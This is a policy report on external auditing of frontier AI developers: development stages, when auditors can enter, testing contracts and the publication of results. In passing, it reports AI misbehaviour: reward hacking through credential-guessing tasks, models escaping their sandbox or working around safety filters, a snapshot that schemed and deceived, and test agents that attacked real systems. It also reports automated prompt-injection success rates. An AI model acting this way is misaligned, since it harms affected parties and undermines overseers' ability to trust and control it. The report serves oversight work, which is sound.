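# How external audits can be built into AI model development, and where firms could set joint standards

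## What an external audit is, and how an AI model is built

In an external audit of an AI developer, an independent outside party compares the firm's models, safeguards or working practices with stated claims or standards, using information that the public does not see. Accountants have long examined companies' books before investors rely on them, and laboratories have long tested electrical goods before shops sell them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders check AI systems less rigorously than they check consumer products or food supply chains.

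The most important developers for this report are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a great deal of material, most of which never leaves the firm. An auditor can examine only the material that exists at the time of the audit, so it helps to know the order in which the firm produces it.

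### How a developer builds a model

The developer first decides how large a model to train, how much computing power to use and which abilities to aim for. It records these choices in budgets and design documents. Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. So an auditor could ask at this stage which tests the firm intends to run on the new model.

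Next, staff collect the data (text, images and recordings), remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material, which can include dangerous technical knowledge. An auditor could inspect the sources, the filters and samples of what the filters removed. The public sees far less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives sizes only as broad ranges (more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text and more than a billion images). It names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the private datasets only as covering a diverse set of domains. The latest collection date it gives is 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union, so an auditor who had inspected the data that spring would have missed some of it. OpenAI also generated part of the data with its earlier models, so tracing the source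 of an odd behaviour in Astra might mean examining those models too.

The first large training run, or pre-training, turns the data into a model. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular way of behaving. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, during training, which let a tester see when an ability first appeared. These copies and the logs of the run are the main things to examine at this stage.

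Post-training then shapes behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for results that people or an automatic checker approve. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Much of the recent progress in capability has come from post-training, so examining only the base model would miss a good deal.

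Things can also go wrong at this stage in ways that are hard to see from outside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one case. Some of the simulated tasks in which the model practised using a computer inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in tasks it had not trained on. Staff reviewed every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs. An outsider would have needed the practice tasks, the scoring code and transcripts of the model's attempts to find the fault at its source. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, which let a tester measure what a model could do if somebody got past those safeguards.

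Two research projects give an idea of how much material there is to audit. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with its entire "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, piece of data and software dependency that went into the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) came with a separate checkpoint for each stage of post-training, the training datasets, and the pairs of better and worse answers used to teach preferences. Commercial developers have similar records but publish very little of them, so an auditor would ask to see them in confidence.

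Firms often use a finished or nearly finished model internally before releasing it. Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. The public learned the details in April, when Anthropic published a system card and announced that only a small number of partners would get access. Until then, the evidence consisted of the review, records of who could use the model and for what, and whatever the firm's monitoring picked up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internal use as an area outsiders know particularly little about.

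To release a model, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window, tools, and filters that block dangerous requests. Most people only use this combination, which can behave very differently from the model alone. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable, which is for general use, blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users, so a test of one does not establish how the other behaves. After release, developers continue to retrain models, adjust filters and connect new sources of information, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

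The decisions a firm makes while building a model are also evidence for an auditor. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the firm then paused certain training for two weeks, held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer, and restarted a large run on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of this. An auditor could read the requirements, examine the state of the systems on 28 August, and ask who agreed to the restart.

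### What counts as an audit

For Brundage and colleagues, an auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards, and needs non-public information to do both. As a current example, they cite METR's review of Anthropic's written argument about the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, but say that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist.

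An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, for instance, tested how well Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on a public test, but OpenAI suspected that the training data included material from that test. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and, during the test, found and used two previously unknown flaws. An auditor might use that result, rerun the test, or ask whether 20 flaws in one program can support OpenAI's conclusion.

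In red-teaming, people or programs test a model by trying to make it misbehave, as a hostile user would. Gray Swan, a security company, has an automated attacker called Shade that plants hidden instructions in material a coding model will read. Anthropic reports that Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with one layer of protection off, and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87%. The success rate depends heavily on the attacker, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is safe.

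A firm's internal audit team reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might organise such a team. The team could examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. For example, it could check whether the firm's logs capture the interactions that matter in live operation. The team is supposed to have unrestricted access to information inside the firm, which few outsiders can expect, but it works for the company it audits. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks of any kind yet cover company-wide governance at AI developers, as opposed to particular models and security controls.

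Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. A public body could in principle carry out a full audit, but these institutes have mostly tested models, leaving developers' decisions and working practices largely unexamined.

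### Why outsiders, and what insiders reply

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave all this to the firm. They doubt that a developer can fully understand the risks of its own systems, and they worry about groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. A developer also has conflicting incentives. It is trying to move fast and win customers while deciding whether its product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

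Some of the better evidence for this comes from a developer, Anthropic, which wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught its recent incidents. In one incident, a partner noticed late versions of Fable 5.1 reading files outside their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but the earlier model's behaviour had apparently gone unnoticed until then.

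A few incidents at one company cannot establish how often its staff miss what outside auditors would find, or the reverse. Anthropic's own staff tracked down the faulty training tasks, and the company found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters by monitoring internal use. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little chance of finding either.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, takes roughly this view. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" their work. Outsiders can confirm the firm's results, try different methods, or lend expertise the firm lacks. The Forum adds that few organisations are equipped to do this well, and that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power.

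Gray Swan, for example, had labelled some earlier results as coming from Claude models "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning before the answer. A change in the default settings of Anthropic's interface had switched that reasoning on. The 9.26% figure for Fable 5.1 is also misleading. A safety filter diverted most of the traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded, so anyone who saw only the headline number would have blamed the wrong model. This is at least as good a reason to tell outsiders more about the system they are testing as it is to rely on insiders, the conclusion a sceptical developer might draw.

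Brundage and colleagues agree with the Frontier Model Forum that auditing complements internal safety work and does not replace it, but they differ over who should direct the audit. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge when and how deep. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and to widen an examination when they find something of concern. Both sides have a stake in the answer. The Forum's members are the firms that auditors would examine, and several of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, whose work is assessing models. Hiring an outside auditor also doesn't guarantee a sound audit. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite them as a warning about auditors who depend on a few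 large clients.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is not yet settled at what point in development the auditor comes in, or what the firm has to show it.

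## The points in development at which auditors can enter

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developing a powerful model and using it inside the firm can already put the public at risk. A firm might comply with the accord by showing each model to an outsider a week or two before release, but if METR is right, the danger can begin before that review. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, puts it more bluntly: "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) The article appeared the week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

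An auditor could enter before or during the first large training run, during post-training, before internal use, before release, or after release. The developer has a different decision to make at each point, and fewer ways to change the model as development proceeds.

### Before and during the first training run

Before a large training run, the developer is deciding whether to start, how big to make the model and what data to use. There is no model to test yet, but an auditor can read the training design, inspect the data and its filters, check the security of the computers, and look at results from smaller models. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) proposes assessing the risks of a slightly smaller system before anyone approves a larger one. Developers would register their most powerful experiments in advance, and a publicly accountable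 institution would have the final say on whether the experiments go ahead. The firm would also decide beforehand how to respond to a worrying test result, and could write some of those decisions into the training code so that the run stops automatically.

Changes take little work at this stage. The auditor can also improve the tests, and the Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the designs can still change. This is also the time to agree on which records to keep. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about a deployed system's failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the beginning. Similarly, if the firm doesn't save checkpoints and transcripts during training, an auditor who arrives three months later can't examine them.

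Bringing auditors in early can delay a developer's work and expose its secrets. Expensive chips may sit idle while the auditor reads, and training designs and data recipes are among the things a firm least wants its competitors to see. It is also uncertain how much an early audit can reveal. METR wants developers to forecast what their future models will be able to do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. But Sharkey and colleagues concede that the amount of computing power doesn't accurately predict when a particular ability will emerge. An auditor can check a dataset once if the firm fixes it in advance, but when a model trains on the results of its own actions, the auditor has to keep checking throughout training.

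During a training run, the developer has to decide whether to continue, change course or stop. An auditor can test a saved checkpoint on separate machines while training continues, so the audit need not slow the run. But a half-trained base model doesn't behave like a finished assistant, so plain questions may not reveal what it can do. Testers can train it further on the task they care about. Sharkey and colleagues suggest treating its performance after that training as a rough upper limit on what clever prompting could achieve.

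If a checkpoint turns out to be far better at finding software flaws than predicted in the plan, the firm can tighten its security, change the data for the rest of the run, or stop. If the problem comes from data the model has already trained on, the surest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there, which might take weeks on tens of thousands of chips. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argues that testing during training is still worthwhile, because a developer that catches a misaligned model early can change its methods and try again. Without such tests, the developer may discover the misalignment only through an accident.

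### Post-training and the first internal users

Throughout post-training, the developer decides which practice tasks to use, what to reward and when to stop. This stage can change a model greatly with very little computing power. Sharkey and colleagues cite a technique that drastically improved a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the computing power used for its initial training. They conclude that the depth of an audit should depend on how much a phase of training may add to a model's abilities, however short the phase is.

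At this stage, an auditor can examine the practice tasks, the scoring code and the model's attempts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates what a firm can provide. Its evidence on training covers evaluations of the practice environments, monitoring of the training data, and red-teaming of that monitoring. Problems are still fairly easy to fix, because the firm can remove a bad task, return to a checkpoint from before the task was in use, and resume training.

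For the developer, the main drawback is disruption, since staff have to explain a model that may change every few days. The auditor risks spoiling its own tests, because a pass means little if the developer has seen the questions and adjusted training until the model passed. The *Alignment Risk Update* discusses this danger in a section on "Goodharting" (after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), and the pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) includes a section on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. An auditor could also hold back some tests for the final version of the model.

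Before internal use, the firm decides who in the company may use the model, for what, and with which tools. METR treats this as the latest acceptable point to test for dangerous capabilities. A model that writes code inside the company may have access to systems that no customer can reach. At this point, the firm can still narrow the model's permissions, add monitoring, or keep it away from sensitive work. Delaying internal use loses the firm working time, because its own researchers want the new model.

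Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to review a model quickly. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, staff ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. They missed the most concerning behaviours, which the firm found only later, when it monitored internal use. The staff knew the model and had full access to it, so I expect an outsider with one day would do worse.

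An auditor who wants to influence this decision therefore has to start during post-training, or the firm has to introduce the model in stages. Sharkey and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which more people get access only once the previous stage looks safe. Inside a company, that could mean giving 50 users access with limited tools for two weeks and having an auditor read the monitoring records before the company decides about everyone else.

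### Before and after release

Shortly before release, the developer decides whether to offer the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Only now can the auditor test something close to what customers will use, including the filters. For open-ended testing, the Frontier Model Forum prefers that outsiders test representative models that the firm is about to deploy or has already deployed, so that the findings reflect real abilities "rather than development artifacts".

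*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) separates the evaluation of a base model from that of each health product built on it. Product evaluation often ends with a clinical pilot, a staged rollout or a silent "shadow" trial, in which the system runs alongside real work without affecting it. An auditor's approval of the base model therefore does not cover a medical assistant that uses it.

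By this time the firm has usually reserved computing capacity to serve customers and may have announced a launch date. It can strengthen a filter, restrict access or postpone the launch, but more training could mean repeating tests that it has already paid for. Any delay costs sales, which puts pressure on the auditor as well as the firm.

After release, the firm decides whether to leave the system alone, restrict it, change it or withdraw it. Auditors can examine incidents and how people actually use the system, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) takes six categories of monitoring from NIST, the US standards agency, and applies them to audits. They range from whether a system still performs reliably to how people act on its answers and how it affects society. Auditing at this point doesn't delay the launch, though it takes staff time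 and raises questions about users' privacy. The drawback is that people may already have been harmed.

External auditors who can test only the public version of a model also have a harder job. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the public version's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may leave auditors with too few results to draw conclusions.

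All this assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, correct it or see what people do with it. It can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. Sharkey and colleagues think that protecting society from a dangerous system becomes exceptionally difficult, perhaps impossible, once copies have spread widely, and they oppose publishing weights unless an audit has shown the risks to be small enough. The last audit before the weights are published is the last one that can prevent harm, so it has to cover what the model could become after someone else retrains it. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable in these cases to let evaluators retrain the model themselves.

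### Early versions and final versions

The later auditors test a model, the closer it is likely to be to the version the public will use, but the less time the developer has to fix it. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The company gave Apollo Research an early snapshot to test, and Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo advised against deploying it. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Apollo as saying that the snapshot schemed and deceived at very high rates in situations where deception was useful, and that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

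Anthropic replied that its own staff had observed similar behavior. It attributed the results largely, though not entirely, to a severe fault in that snapshot, which obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) too readily. Anthropic had not yet corrected the fault when Apollo ran its tests.

Both sides could be right. Apollo described the version it had, and Anthropic had time to improve it, which is the point of testing early. But the public then needed to know whether the final version still schemed. A comment quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, calls it a "strange choice" not to engage Apollo again for the final evaluation. I agree, because after such a serious early warning, the same evaluators should test the model again, even if only briefly.

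OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers' safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, so giving assessors early access appears practical.

Auditors who enter late may still test a version that differs from the released one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a test period of 20 business days, leaving evaluators with a copy too different from the one customers get. The auditor needs a list of the changes made since its copy and a short test of the final candidate. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at the second of their four assurance levels, auditors develop a statistical signature of the model to check that the version they examined is the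 one in use.

Another reason to take early versions seriously is that people may already be using them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic calls the final model "greatly improved". The improvement is reassuring for later customers, but it did not protect the systems that the earlier versions could reach while the firm was using them. If an auditor finds a fault in a version that staff are about to use, the fault matters largely regardless of whether the final model will share it.

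### How often to come back

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the faster-changing parts of a company more often. Governance, safety culture, security, incident-handling procedures and release gates (points a model may not pass until it meets certain conditions) change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Each training run, round of post-training, release or incident can trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the deployed system's behaviour, its settings and how people use it, and alert the auditor when something moves outside the agreed limits. A lead auditor would combine the findings.

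They add that even a slow-changing part of the firm may need more frequent visits if a failure there would be very harmful, or if the auditor wants to offer a high level of confidence.

Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research had earlier sorted audits by what they examine, distinguishing system evaluations, training-design audits, deployment audits, security audits and governance audits. A deployment audit checks whether the firm is deliberately giving a model too much access to the world, and a security audit checks whether the model could get that access by accident or theft. Most of these categories fit into the later scheme. Governance and security get a regular review, a new training design or deployment triggers an audit, and system evaluations happen both at set events and through monitoring.

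The two proposals differ more over what triggers an audit and when it must happen. Sharkey and colleagues want one whenever the firm proposes to change a system's "affordances", meaning its tools, permissions and other opportunities to act. Connecting a model to the internet would count, as would letting more people use it. Sharkey and colleagues also want a new audit when the firm changes a database that the model searches, since new material can give the model new abilities. A large developer might make such changes every day, so it is more realistic to have software monitor the small ones, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and call in people when an alert looks serious.

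For large training runs, I think the older proposal is better, in which Sharkey and colleagues want an assessment and an approval before the run starts. Brundage and colleagues describe event-based reviews as testing whether the firm put its controls in place and made appropriate decisions. An auditor could do that after the run, when the findings can improve the next run but come too late to stop a bad one.

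Either way, somebody has to define what triggers an audit. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it rests on and say what would count as a material change, but they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change in capability should require a new audit. Even "release" can be ambiguous. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that launch partners apparently had access to Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published its analysis. An audit contract would have to say whether giving a model to a few partners counts as a release.

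### A worked calendar

In this invented example, a developer trains a model for 12 weeks and then spends 8 weeks on post-training. Staff start using the model in week 16, while post-training is still going on, and the firm plans to release it in week 24. All dates count completed weeks since the start of training.

At the start of post-training, the firm adds a faulty practice task that rewards the model for guessing passwords. An auditor needs two weeks to find the fault. To fix it, the firm returns to the base model from week 12, repeats the post-training done so far, finishes the rest, and takes the same four weeks as before to prepare the release.

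| Auditor enters | What the auditor can examine | Fault found | Internal use by then | Release after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 8 | Training data, unfinished base model, drafts of the practice tasks | Week 10, if the bad task is in the drafts | None | Week 24, on time |
| Week 15 | Partly post-trained model, practice tasks, transcripts | Week 17 | 1 week | Week 29, 5 weeks late |
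| Week 22 | Nearly final model with its filters | Week 24 | 8 weeks | Week 36, 12 weeks late |

An auditor who enters in week 8 gets the best result but needs some luck. The model has not yet learned to guess passwords, so the auditor has to spot the fault by reading the task, which must already exist. In week 15, the auditor can observe the behaviour and use a set of transcripts to see where it came from. By week 22 the behaviour is just as visible, but fixing the cause would delay the release by three months. Most managers would be tempted to add a filter that blocks password guessing and release on time. The filter might work, but the model would still have the underlying tendency to guess passwords.

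Entering in week 15 is still slightly too late, because the finding arrives a week after staff have started using the model. If the auditor entered in week 13, the finding would come in week 15, before any staff had used the model, and the release would slip by three weeks.

The best time for auditors to enter depends on the fault. Suppose dangerous biology papers got through the filter and the model started learning from them in the first week. If the firm has to restart training from scratch, an auditor who enters in week 8 reports in week 10, and the release moves to week 34. If the auditor enters in week 15, the release moves to week 41, and if in week 22, to week 48. Finding this problem before training would cause the least delay. If the firm instead adds a bad batch of tasks in week 18, the auditors who entered in weeks 8 and 15 have already finished, and only the one who enters in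 week 22 has a chance of noticing.

A single visit will always miss something. With three visits, I would spend a few days on the plans and data before training, do the main tests from week 13, and check the release candidate in week 22. An auditor who could only come once should choose week 13. Compared with one visit, three would require the developer to pay for more of its staff's time and the auditor to have a broader team. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a development role with no counterpart on the audit team "can't be audited".

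### When releases come faster than audits

According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. If each model had needed a separate four-week audit, roughly the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues take from the EU's code of practice, the total would have been 16 weeks of auditing. More than two full teams would have had to work throughout the seven weeks. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, or $1.2 million to $2.4 million for all four. Google can afford that, but it would be harder to find enough auditors and give them time with staff who are preparing the next launch.

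Auditors can have more time than release dates suggest, because models released two weeks apart may have spent months training in parallel. An auditor who enters during post-training can use those months, while one who waits for release candidates gets a new candidate every two weeks. Frequent releases are therefore a good reason to bring auditors in earlier.

They also make it necessary to share work between audits. One review of the company's governance or security can cover every model it releases that year. If two products use the same weights, one examination of the training and the underlying model can cover both, and the auditor only has to test the safeguards separately. Anthropic published a single system card for one such pair, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. When several models are built from the same base model, one review of the data and the first training run can cover them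 all, but each needs its own examination of post-training.

Small updates are harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) supplemented the previous card to cover Claude Opus 4.1, and still included tests of safeguards, agentic safety, alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Charnock and colleagues think basic access and little extra information may be enough for a minor update, and they reserve the deepest access for large jumps in ability. But the technique Sharkey and colleagues describe shows that a small amount of training doesn't guarantee a minor update. The auditor therefore needs to run a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions and compare the results.

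A developer can also compare a new model with the most capable one it has already assessed. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. If that is correct, an auditor could reuse much of the earlier work on the most harm a model could do. The auditor would still have to test how the new model tends to behave, because a less capable model can be more inclined to deceive people or ignore instructions. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so the auditor would also have to check it before reusing older results.

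## How outside testing before release works

Outsiders mostly examine new models by testing them in the last few weeks before release, and this practice is fairly recent. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch complained that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to a model since. It identified only one recent case in which a developer had let outside evaluators in before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but only versions that had already been through safety training.

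Outside testers now get access to models far more often. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports from 2025 alone that METR produced with a developer's cooperation, and AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years. Developers also share more with testers, including versions without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can still strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public gets to read.

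### The agreement

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates each step, from first access on 26 October 2026 to release on 17 November.

Before testing can start, the tester and the developer need a contract. Developers usually negotiate a separate one each time, and the public rarely sees the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is an exception, because it reproduces clauses from the company's agreements with testers, all of whom sign non-disclosure agreements. Under one clause, testers may use their work for research and publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and anything the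 tester creates or discovers using a model, version or snapshot that is not yet public.

Suppose a tester finds that an early snapshot deceives users, and OpenAI corrects the fault before release. The snapshot never becomes public, so the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to publish it. Another excerpt is less restrictive because it exempts results from the publicly available version and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

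METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. According to METR (2026), both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it defends such arrangements as a way to experiment with how outside testing should work.

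In its work with Anthropic, METR drafts a summary, Anthropic can review and edit it, and METR signs off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. They expect different terms in future.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money, including METR, which accepts free model access but no fee.

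### Versions and access

SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same checkpoint. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get. One lacked the classifiers, separate filters that detect dangerous biological requests, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. A version that OpenAI calls "railfree" had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. A tester can compare these versions to find out which layer of protection is stopping a request.

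Another reason to give evaluators deeper access than users have, according to AI Lab Watch, is that if the evaluators can't get anything dangerous out of a model, users probably can't either.

By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready for the public, and it gives them more access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, in 2025, assessors received early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results. Several also received the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This text can reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test), which assessors might not detect from the answers alone.

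A tester may also depend heavily on the developer's own information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on its own earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days of access through an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model), but used its own tests only to complement these sources. This is a sensible way to use ten days, but it means that a mistake in Anthropic's scores could carry over into METR's conclusion.

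Some outsiders review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also invited subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much its advice would help a novice.

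### From first access to launch

SecureBio got access on a Monday and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. It could work so fast because it already had its tests. It gave the model sets of difficult biology questions, had it rebuild published biological AI tools, and measured how often it refused hazardous and harmless requests. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

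On a test of practical virology, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the human expert average of 21.6%. The more important result came from a SecureBio test that measures whether a model will help somebody get around the safety screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even with their classifiers off, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

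An ordinary customer would not have noticed, because the versions with full safeguards blocked every request. SecureBio still considered this its most consequential finding, because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers and OpenAI may turn classifiers off for trusted users. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one without classifiers now refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday, 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday.

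OpenAI had time to make a change and have the model tested again because SecureBio's early report arrived 18 days before launch. If SecureBio had first mentioned the problem in its final report, OpenAI would have had only a weekend and a Monday to deal with it. The 100% result in the second test shows only that the model refuses the requests in that benchmark, and SecureBio had just a week to find out how it handled anything else.

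Testing can also go wrong on the tester's side. In one cybersecurity test, AISI gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work around 1 October. A developer launching in September would probably have had to do without the riskiest tests.

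### Publication

Results reach the public through the system card, a document the developer issues with a model, or through the tester's own report. SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report on 2 December, 15 days after the release. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Developers and testers can describe the same work differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's external evaluators. In the system card, Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its researchers, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". But METR (2026) says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. Both statements can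 be true, but a reader who sees only the system card could easily think that an outsider had checked more than METR did.

Results can also be weeks old by the time they are published. Anthropic gave METR an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR's observations date from 23 September 2026, 47 days before they appeared in the system card. In the meantime, METR finished a separate assessment based on much more internal information, and METR (2026) refers readers to that assessment instead for its broader view of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic.

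Much less is public about testing by the US government. OpenAI says it works with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but does not describe the terms. The White House completed a framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them. The related 30-day review is voluntary and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gives the government no power to block a launch.

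One government can also limit another's access to models for testing. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AISI, then reversed this in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

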